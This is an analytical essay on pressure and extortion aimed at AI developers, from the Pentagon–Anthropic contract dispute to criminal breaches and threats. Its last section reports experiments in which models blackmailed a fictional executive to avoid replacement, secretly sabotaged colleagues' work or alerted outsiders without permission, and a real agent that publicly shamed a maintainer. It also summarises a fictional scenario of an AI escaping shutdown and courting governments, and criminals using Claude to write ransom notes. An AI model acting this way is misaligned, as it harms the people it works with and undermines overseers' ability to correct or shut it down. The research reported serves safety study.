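In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the AI company Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, while also negotiating with Anthropic's competitors. This is the best-documented case of a government pressuring one developer while dealing with its rivals, although the two sides dispute whether the pressure was legitimate.

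The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the early events. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the company nevertheless won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

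On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would name it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, and would stop it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

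Anthropic refused in public two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and offered to help it switch to another. On the day of the deadline, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had turned down the Pentagon's "best and final" offer.

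Meanwhile, the Pentagon was talking to Google and OpenAI, and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand." Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of February 26. The total later grew to almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

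At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Late that night, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, in Tom's Hardware, described the agreement's conditions as the same two that Anthropic had insisted on.

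The Pentagon and Anthropic kept negotiating. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation letter, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, much less than Hegseth had announced.

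Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says that designation rests on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed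 the request on November 18.

### The government's case

Any buyer may decide what to pay for. The Pentagon wanted every contract to include the same clause letting it use AI for any lawful purpose, and a company that disliked the clause could turn down the work. Hegseth also argued that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier able to forbid some missions holds a veto without having been elected. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor. On this view, the parallel talks were normal purchasing, since a buyer with several possible suppliers usually negotiates with more than one.

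The security argument goes further, because it is meant to justify removing Claude even from contractors' military work. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon, he argued, would be relying on a "black box" run by a hostile company. He thought the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic sought limits beyond those in the law and criticized the Pentagon in the press.

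Michael later gave the court two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned that Anthropic might build guardrails into its products without disclosing them.

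The appeals court found much of this reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motives, and that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for, and that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of advocating those views.

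Lin read the facts differently. The evidence before the district court showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. Lin described the limits on military use as purely contractual. The ordinary commercial version of Claude had produced some of the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

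These findings do not fully answer Katsas, because a model that nobody can alter after delivery may still carry a restriction from its training. Testing should find most such restrictions, though perhaps not one that appears only in an unusual battlefield situation. The Pentagon therefore had a respectable reason to keep Claude out of weapons systems. That reason does not justify forbidding a military contractor from using Claude for unrelated work, or threatening to take the product by force of law. As Anthropic's lawyer argued in May, a government can choose not to buy a model it finds unsuitable (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

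The distinction also matters to other developers. A supplier that loses a contract loses one customer, but a supplier banned from dealing with that customer's other suppliers can lose much more. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If so, the punishment was partly aimed at companies that had not yet decided. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

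### What the employees' letter changed

The letter addressed the right problem. Its stated aim was to create "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*), which is close to what game theorists call common knowledge. The letter was public and its organizers verified the signatures, so anyone at either company could see that employees of the other objected too.

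But the signers could make only their own views common knowledge, and they did not decide what their companies would sign. They were also few at first. By Axios's figures, the early signers at Google made up less than one in a thousand of its parent company's employees. More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. That letter may have carried more weight because Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

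The letter could still have raised the cost of yielding. If angry staff raise that cost from $4 million to $7 million in the three-firm game, a firm should refuse whenever it sees more than a 30% chance that both rivals will refuse, down from 60%. This would help even if no firm learned anything new about its rivals.

It is hard to tell whether anything like this happened. OpenAI signed one day after the letter appeared, and the government punished Anthropic anyway. On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against domestic surveillance, including the use of personal data bought from companies. Pressure from employees may have contributed, but OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, and Altman had stated the red lines before the deal. Some employees of both companies later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's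 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google moved toward a deal for classified work, and more than 560 of its employees signed another letter against it, as ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported.

The signers' claim that the tactic works only when developers don't know each other's positions was too strong. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had other suppliers, because Hegseth had said so. If xAI had already accepted the terms, publishing everyone's position would have shown Anthropic that a united refusal was impossible. Any competitor that settled also stood to win the business Anthropic lost, and talking does not help in that version of the game.

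It is also unclear whether OpenAI yielded. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the company's contract, which permits "all lawful purposes", the phrase at the center of the dispute. The contract prohibits using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that its red lines are better protected than Anthropic's were because it runs the models in its own cloud with its own safeguards, keeps its engineers involved, and ties the contract to the laws and policies in force when it signed. Someone who cares about contractual limits would probably say that OpenAI gave way, while someone who cares about technical control might say that it got more than Anthropic had.

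A list of who refused and who yielded would have left all this out. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company. Being able to compare the actual clauses before the deadline could have been more useful to the companies than a declaration of solidarity, because Anthropic might have learned that the Pentagon would accept technical safeguards in place of some contractual ones, or that it was offering OpenAI something it had not offered Anthropic.

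Later targets can also learn from what refusal cost Anthropic. The company told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. By September the court had noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A high valuation does not show that the punishment was harmless, and few companies could afford two lawsuits against the government. But if the next target in the three-firm game concludes that punishment would cost it $5 million rather than $10 million, it should refuse whenever the chance that both rivals will refuse is above 20%.

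### An AI that writes to dozens of governments

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which an AI system tries to split a much larger group. It is useful as a thought experiment but is not evidence of what AI systems will do. In the scenario, the US government orders a company to shut down Agent-4, which probably has its own goals. Agent-4 has already copied itself to computers abroad. It spreads its weights across the internet and then contacts the political leaders of several dozen countries.

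Agent-4 tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance. It offers military and technological help, and promises that each country can monitor it and shut it down at any time. It warns that countries that decline will fall behind those that accept. It also suggests to leaders who seem receptive that it could help them personally. This splitting attempt relies mostly on offers and false claims. The warning about falling behind works like a threat, but other countries would do most of the harm.

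In response, the United States threatens sanctions against any government that hosts Agent-4. It offers a share of 15% of American AI computing power and access to a safer model to countries that let American inspectors search their data centers for Agent-4. The closest American allies all agree. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse to sign and begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks. By the end of the year, Agent-4 has enough influence over weapons to bargain for a quarter of the universe beyond Earth.

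A leader who received such a message would first want to see the messages sent to others. An AI that promises two neighbors an advantage over each other has lied to at least one of them, and they can discover this without trusting each other much. They could also compare the exact promises about monitoring and shutdown. A report that a government had tried and failed to remove Agent-4 would matter more than any assurances.

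The leader would also need to know which governments had accepted and what they had handed over. "Everyone else is doing it" is Agent-4's best argument, and it might be false at first but become true within weeks. Asking other governments would not be enough, because those that had accepted would have good reason to deny it. The inspections in the scenario would provide better evidence, but they come from a country that many of the leaders already distrust. Inspectors from several rival countries would be more convincing.

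Private inducements are the hardest to uncover. If Agent-4 offers a president help against domestic opponents, the president will not forward that part of the message, so other officials would need a way to report it. Relying on unanimity would also be a mistake. In a group of 25 governments with the payoffs of the three-firm game, each government would have to be about 98% sure that each of the others would refuse before refusing itself. Governments would do better with a defense that works even if some of them give in, such as cutting off the networks of any country that hosts the system.

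### When sharing reveals who has yielded

One objection to developers sharing their positions is that this can also reveal that one of them has given in. If the others learn that a developer has already agreed to remove a safeguard, they may give in too, as the coercer wanted.

The companies themselves still benefit from knowing whether their rivals have yielded. Suppose each of a firm's two rivals has a 20% chance of having secretly yielded, and will otherwise refuse. There is a 64% chance that both will refuse, so the firm refuses too. It loses $3.6 million on average, because its refusal fails if either rival has yielded. If it could first learn whether they had yielded, it would refuse only when neither had, and its average loss would fall to about $1.4 million. It would not miss any chance of a successful joint refusal, because that is possible only when nobody has yielded.

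The public may benefit when a company refuses without knowing that its rivals have given in. The refusal keeps at least one safeguard in place and may lead to a court ruling or a public debate that helps others. If the company knew about its rivals, it would sometimes give in too. That is a drawback of sharing information, but it seems wrong to keep a company ignorant so that it will make a sacrifice for everyone else. A company that would refuse alone on principle can still do so once it knows the facts, as Anthropic did after Hegseth told it about the other vendors.

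Secrecy also makes it harder to expose false claims that a rival has yielded. A company that gave in because it believed such a claim may be able to reverse its decision, but only if it learns the truth before it deletes the safeguard or hands over the data. Companies should therefore share information early, before their answers to a demand are final.

The companies can also limit what they reveal. Each could give a trusted intermediary a sealed pledge to refuse if all the others do. If every company has pledged, the intermediary announces it to all of them at once, which creates common knowledge. If not, it says only that the group is not unanimous. The coercer then does not learn which company to press hardest. Players in Cason and Mui's experiment gave that information away when the leader could read their messages. The protection is weak with only three companies, because two that had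 pledged could work out who had not as soon as they spoke to each other. A company could also pledge falsely, especially if it hopes to win the others' contracts.

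## Criminal extortion of AI companies and through their models

Unlike the Pentagon officials, who made their demands under their own names, criminals hide their identities, and they may not care much which AI company they attack. In spring 2026, a group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into free software that thousands of companies use. Its victims included Mistral, a French AI developer, and Mercor, which supplies training data to several competing developers. Both companies then faced extortion.

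### Mistral's code goes up for sale

On May 11 a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, reached a Mistral developer's device through TanStack, a free toolkit for building user interfaces. For about three hours, customers who installed Mistral's software packages for using its models could get tampered versions. The next day, Mistral (2026) published a security advisory that listed the tampered versions, explained how to find them, and told customers to replace any passwords and keys that the affected computers could access.

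Within days, a forum post under TeamPCP's name offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported that the seller promised to deal with only one buyer and threatened to leak everything within a week if nobody bought. The post included no samples, but a Mistral spokesperson said the attackers had passed on an extract with code for managing customers and billing, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*. One repository's name suggested a bid for work with the drug company Pfizer.

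TeamPCP's offer to sell Mistral's code was blackmail, because the group had set a date for the leak and, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, invited Mistral to buy. TeamPCP might have denied that this was extortion. When it put code from the software host GitHub on sale the same month, it wrote that "this is not a ransom", as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Selling stolen goods to a stranger is a different crime, but TeamPCP's offer put Mistral in the position of bidding against strangers for its own code. A secret sale could have hurt the company more than a leak, since it would at least have noticed a leak.

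Mistral told reporters that the attackers had briefly accessed a code management system but had not reached its core repositories, hosted services, user data or research environments. Its advisory mentions neither the stolen repositories nor the $25,000. Customers who read only the advisory would have learned how to clean a computer, but not that someone was selling files that might concern their business. If the code was as unimportant as Mistral said, most customers lost nothing by not knowing about the sale, but a company named in the list of files would still have wanted Mistral to contact it.

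It is not publicly known whether anyone paid. For a company that stood to lose $3 million from a leak, paying $25,000 would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a leak by one percentage point, but payment might not have lowered that chance at all. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that code resembling the May material was on sale again. If it was the same code, at least one copy had survived for four months.

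A promise from TeamPCP would have been hard to rely on. In KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), Google analyst Austin Larsen describes the group as a community of individuals with no single operator. One member's promise to destroy the files might not bind another who has a copy. This also makes any record of which gangs keep their word less reliable, because different people may be using the same name each time.

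The same worm reached the computers of two OpenAI employees at almost the same time. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had taken some login credentials and told users to update its Mac apps, according to *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), from the Russian trade site CNews. CNews mentions no demand, so this seems to have been theft alone. But the two competitors were hit in the same week, and either could have described the worm to the other without revealing anything of commercial value.

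This kind of sharing did help the police. Australian officers began investigating TeamPCP in April, after several security companies had flagged the group, and arrested two alleged members on August 26, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). The companies' warnings came before the Mistral incident and didn't prevent it. Companies that report an attacker to the police may wait months for a result, and need another way to protect themselves in the meantime.

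### Mercor and its rival customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so it holds material from companies that try to keep secrets from one another. In late March, TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI models, and Mercor was among the companies affected. Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

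Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Lapsus$ had published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer specific questions about the gang's claims. According to Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), Mercor disclosed the breach to its employees and the press on March 31, four days after the attack on LiteLLM, but had not notified state attorneys general by April 9. The law firm was looking for people to sue Mercor, so it had an interest in making the delay look bad, and Mercor may still have been working out whose data was missing.

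Mercor's listing later disappeared from the gang's auction page. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* could not establish why, but suggested that the hackers might have found a buyer. A person familiar with the situation said Mercor had paid the ransom, according to *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The newsletter gave no amount and noted that the hackers might still release or sell the data. The listing's removal is equally consistent with a ransom payment and a sale to someone else, so the evidence that Mercor paid is one unnamed person's account.

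If Mercor did pay the hackers, the payment did little to reassure its customers or prevent lawsuits. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED, reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor indefinitely and that other major AI developers reviewed their contracts with it. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by April 23. The plaintiffs alleged that the breach had exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputed the claims.

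Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* suggests that the customers' main worry was probably that other AI developers would learn how they train their models. This affects whether a ransom is worth paying. Suppose paying $2 million would save a supplier $1.5 million in expected losses and save each of its four customers $1 million. The supplier would refuse if it considered only its own losses. But the five companies together would save $5.5 million, so the customers have reason to press the supplier to pay and to offer it money, though each would prefer that the others provide it. A gang that knows who the customers are can demand a larger ransom.

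A shared supplier is likely to face more pressure to pay than a company that has lost only its own secrets, because its customers can appeal directly to its chief executive. Later victims would prefer that the supplier refuse, but they have no say in the decision.

A gang in this position could also bypass the supplier and write to each customer separately, threatening to sell that customer's files to a competitor unless it pays to have them destroyed. Lapsus$ is not known to have done this. It would be a powerful way to divide the customers, because none of them knows what the others' files contain or what the others would pay for a rival's files.

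The customers could defend themselves by comparing the messages they had received, without having to describe the stolen projects. The supplier could help by giving them all the same account of the demand at the same time, then telling each one privately which of its files were missing. Mercor said it was communicating directly with affected groups as it learned more. If such updates differ between customers, each may wonder what the others know, which a coercer would want.

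### OpenAI's silence in 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models and made no known demand, so this was not extortion. The breach is still relevant to information sharing because nobody outside the company forced it to disclose what had happened.

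OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the story the next year, and other papers carried it, including the Star-Advertiser under the title *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*. According to two people familiar with the incident, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and therefore not a threat to national security.

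The first reason is fair, since customers could have done nothing with the news. The second is weaker, because a company can rarely be sure who is behind an intrusion, and the FBI would have been better placed to check. Other developers might also have wanted to look for the same intruder. Some OpenAI employees worried that China could steal the technology in the same way, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board that security was too weak.

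Three years later, Mistral and Mercor each confirmed a breach within days, but this is weak evidence that companies had become more open. Mistral had to warn customers quickly because the tampered packages could infect them, but it discussed the stolen repositories only after TeamPCP had advertised them. Mercor has not publicly described any ransom. These companies disclosed what others needed to protect themselves and what the criminals had already made public, but were much slower to discuss the demand itself.

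### When criminals use the models

A developer may also learn of extortion because the extortionist is its customer. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in AI Central's *The Criminalization of AI*, Claude helped choose what to steal, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes.

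Jacob Klein of Anthropic said such an operation would once have needed a team of experts, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* (2025). The use of financial records may matter even more than the labor saved, because working out what each victim could afford used to take time and skill.

Anthropic banned the accounts, built new tools to detect similar activity, and gave the authorities technical indicators, which are traces that others can use to recognize the same attacker. The indicators help block a break-in, but they are of little use to an organization that has already received a ransom note. That organization needs to know what the attacker demanded from other victims and whether the threatened leaks took place.

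A developer in Anthropic's position may see an extortion campaign more clearly than any victim, because it can compare many demands from one sender, but it may not know who paid. Its records may also contain the stolen data, so it would have to remove the victims' secrets before sharing those records. Banning the accounts protects only the developer's own service, and a criminal can move to a competitor's model the same day unless the competitor knows what to look for.

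The case of Aur0ra, a ransomware gang, shows how easily no one ends up responsible for issuing a warning. Gambit, a security firm in Tel Aviv, found a server that the gang had accidentally left open to the internet. It held 28 chats from April and May 2026 in which hackers used an AI agent made by the coding company Cursor to break into companies. According to Gambit, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

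*Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) identifies six of the victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a title insurer in Louisiana. The gang named the insurer on its leak site, which usually means that a ransom attempt has failed. Reuters could not establish whether every break-in led to an extortion attempt, or how much Cursor had contributed. Gambit's director of threat intelligence thought it had probably made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster.

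Cursor, its owner SpaceX and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether any of them noticed the campaign or alerted anyone. The public warning came from two outside security firms, Gambit and the Singapore-based CloudSek, and Satter's article appeared more than three months after the last chat. Anthropic dealt with the criminal directly in the 2025 case, but here the criminal used its model through Cursor, and Anthropic may not have known who the user was. Developers that sell through other companies should agree with them in advance who will contact the victims and the police, because otherwise each may assume the other has done it.

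### Threats of violence

Some people threaten AI companies' staff and offices with violence. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police charged a Texas man, who pleaded not guilty, and found a manifesto in favor of killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. The Wall Street Journal described this attack and several less serious incidents in a July story that the Hindustan Times republished.

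Few of these incidents were coercion. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he had to tell someone, which, taken at face value, was a warning. Another man allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for stealing his work, but demanded nothing. In June a man in Oklahoma wrote that he would bring a pistol to the office to discuss a refund. His message included a demand and fits the definition of extortion, though he may have been owed the money.

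Liferaft, a company that scans social media and the dark web for large corporations, found that digital threats against AI executives and data centers grew sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. Liferaft's business depends on such threats, and its count includes angry posts as well as serious plans. Anthropic says it tracks worrying behavior over time and already knew of several of the people it reported to the police.

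Reports of threats that users type to a chatbot are the hardest to judge. On November 24, 2026, a South Korean man who was angry at Claude's answers wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives as cargo. Anthropic gave his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. On December 2, officers searched his apartment near Seoul, with a tactical unit on call. They found no explosives, and the man said he had been joking. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, in The Straits Times, reports that police told AFP they had closed the case, but other outlets wrote that police were still considering charges.

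This threat came without a demand, so it is evidence only of how reporting works, and the process was rather slow. Anthropic contacted the FBI at once, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026), but the search came eight days after the message, which would have given a real bomber time to post the parcel. In August, Anthropic took four days to tell San Francisco police about a user who claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Dario Amodei "in his sights", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, but for this account it relies on a police report obtained by the San Francisco Standard.

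Critics have a fair complaint about privacy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* points out that Anthropic has not publicly explained why it referred this conversation. It is also unclear whether the FBI saw the whole exchange, including Claude's replies, which could have made a joke easier to recognize. And Anthropic was judging a threat against itself. However, its policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm, and it does not report only threats against itself. In September, it alerted the authorities to a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened a sheriff's office, and prosecutors charged her with a felony.

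False alarms are hard to avoid because real attackers are so rare. Suppose that among a million users, one writes a threat and means it, while 100 write one in anger or as a joke. A reviewer who catches 90% of the real threats and dismisses 99% of the others will still refer more harmless people than dangerous ones. That may be acceptable if a referral leads to a polite visit, but much less so if it leads to an armed raid or a permanent place on a list shared by several companies. Developers should therefore be slower to share names with one another than with the police, unless a threat also concerns another company, as the manifesto in the Altman case did.

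### How often victims pay

Whether extortion is profitable depends on how many victims pay, but victims seldom disclose their payments. The report that Mercor had paid came from an unnamed source. In another case, a leaked chat and a trail of bitcoin revealed that a US government body had paid a gang called Kairos $1 million to suppress stolen files, with clues that pointed to Ohio (Popa, 2026, *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion*). Neither case shows how common payment is.

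Calculating a rate requires knowing how many organizations received a demand, and even the number of victims is uncertain. Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organizations, but the security firm CloudSEK found that the attack on LiteLLM alone had captured secrets from more than 2,500. Many of these organizations probably never received a demand.

Each way of counting also misses some victims. Gangs' leak sites mostly list victims that refused to pay. If a gang breaks into 20 companies and lists eight, the other 12 may have paid, may still be negotiating, or may never have received a demand, so the share that paid could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Tracing bitcoin payments identifies only some of the victims that paid. Police records omit victims that didn't go to the police, and firms that negotiate with gangs know only about their own clients.

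Leaks after payment are even harder to count because a copy may turn up months later, as may have happened with Mistral's code. A figure for broken promises means little without knowing how long someone kept looking for leaks.

AI developers could get better figures on extortion in their own industry because there are so few developers. Each quarter, an intermediary could ask every developer and major supplier whether they had received a demand, whether they had paid, whether they had told the police, and whether data from any earlier case had appeared. Companies with nothing to report would also need to answer, because otherwise nobody could tell whether three companies reporting demands were three out of four or three out of 40.

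## Threats and pressure from AI systems

The criminals who had Claude write ransom notes chose the victims themselves. An AI system can also threaten someone without being asked to, but the clear examples come from experiments. Outside experiments, AI agents have deceived and publicly shamed people, but there is no public record of an AI extorting a developer on its own initiative.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

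In May 2025 Anthropic published a test of Claude Opus 4, then its newest model. In the test, the model worked at a fictional company and read emails suggesting that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reported that Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement would have similar values.

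A month later Anthropic and outside researchers reported a larger study of 16 models from seven developers. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, each model had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness and could read and send company email. It then learned that the company was adopting a global outlook and would replace it immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The researchers counted an email as blackmail only if another model classified it that way and a text search found the right address and threatening words.

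All 16 models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports two blackmail rates in addition to those in the summary.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
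| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The models' emails threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless the executive called off the shutdown, but no real person received them. When the researchers removed the threats to the model and to its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. So finding a secret was not usually enough to make the models exploit it.

The usual objection is that the scenario left the models few other options. They read that the decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. Anthropic conceded that it had forced "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces offer more alternatives. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. But the models could still have accepted failure, and that was the right choice. Grok 3 Beta even described its plan as "risky and unethical"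 in its written reasoning before going ahead.

*Good Models, Bad Choices* treats the skill needed to build a test that elicited blackmail as a sign that the models were fairly safe. This is less reassuring when agents perform many tasks. If one task in a million resembled the test, and a model blackmailed someone in 80% of those, 100 million tasks would produce 80 cases of blackmail.

### Results for newer models

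Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), explains that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, so their results are weaker evidence of how they behave in other situations. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5.

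Other training seems to have had a broader effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained an older model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, and its average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's values lowered the rate to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. These conversations looked nothing like the tests, so the model had probably learned more than how to pass them. Anthropic still says its methods cannot rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

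Those results cover only Claude. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other misbehavior in models from six developers. In 11 of 20 runs of one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment by its fictional colleagues that it had objected to. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found evidence that its user was committing fraud and warned the investors without permission.

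Neither action was coercion, because the models acted directly and gave nobody a choice. A system that recorded only threats would miss both, though the people affected would want to know about them. The researchers were searching for failures and ran each scenario only 20 times per model, so they caution against ranking models by these rates.

### Two maintainers who refused

The best-known real cases involve volunteers who maintain open-source software, to which anyone can propose changes. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the proposal because the project required contributions to come from people. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In a summary that the AI Incident Database reproduces,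 Shambaugh wrote that the agent had tried to shame him into accepting its code.

Lynch and colleagues call this an attempt to coerce him. The case is borderline because the agent harmed him without first threatening to. The post was coercive if it implied that more attacks would follow, or that the agent would retract it once he gave in.

It was also unclear how independently the agent had acted. In *Malicious AI*, Schneier (2026) quoted Shambaugh's concern that such agents might carry out blackmail threats. A reader replied that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. The agent's operator later came forward.

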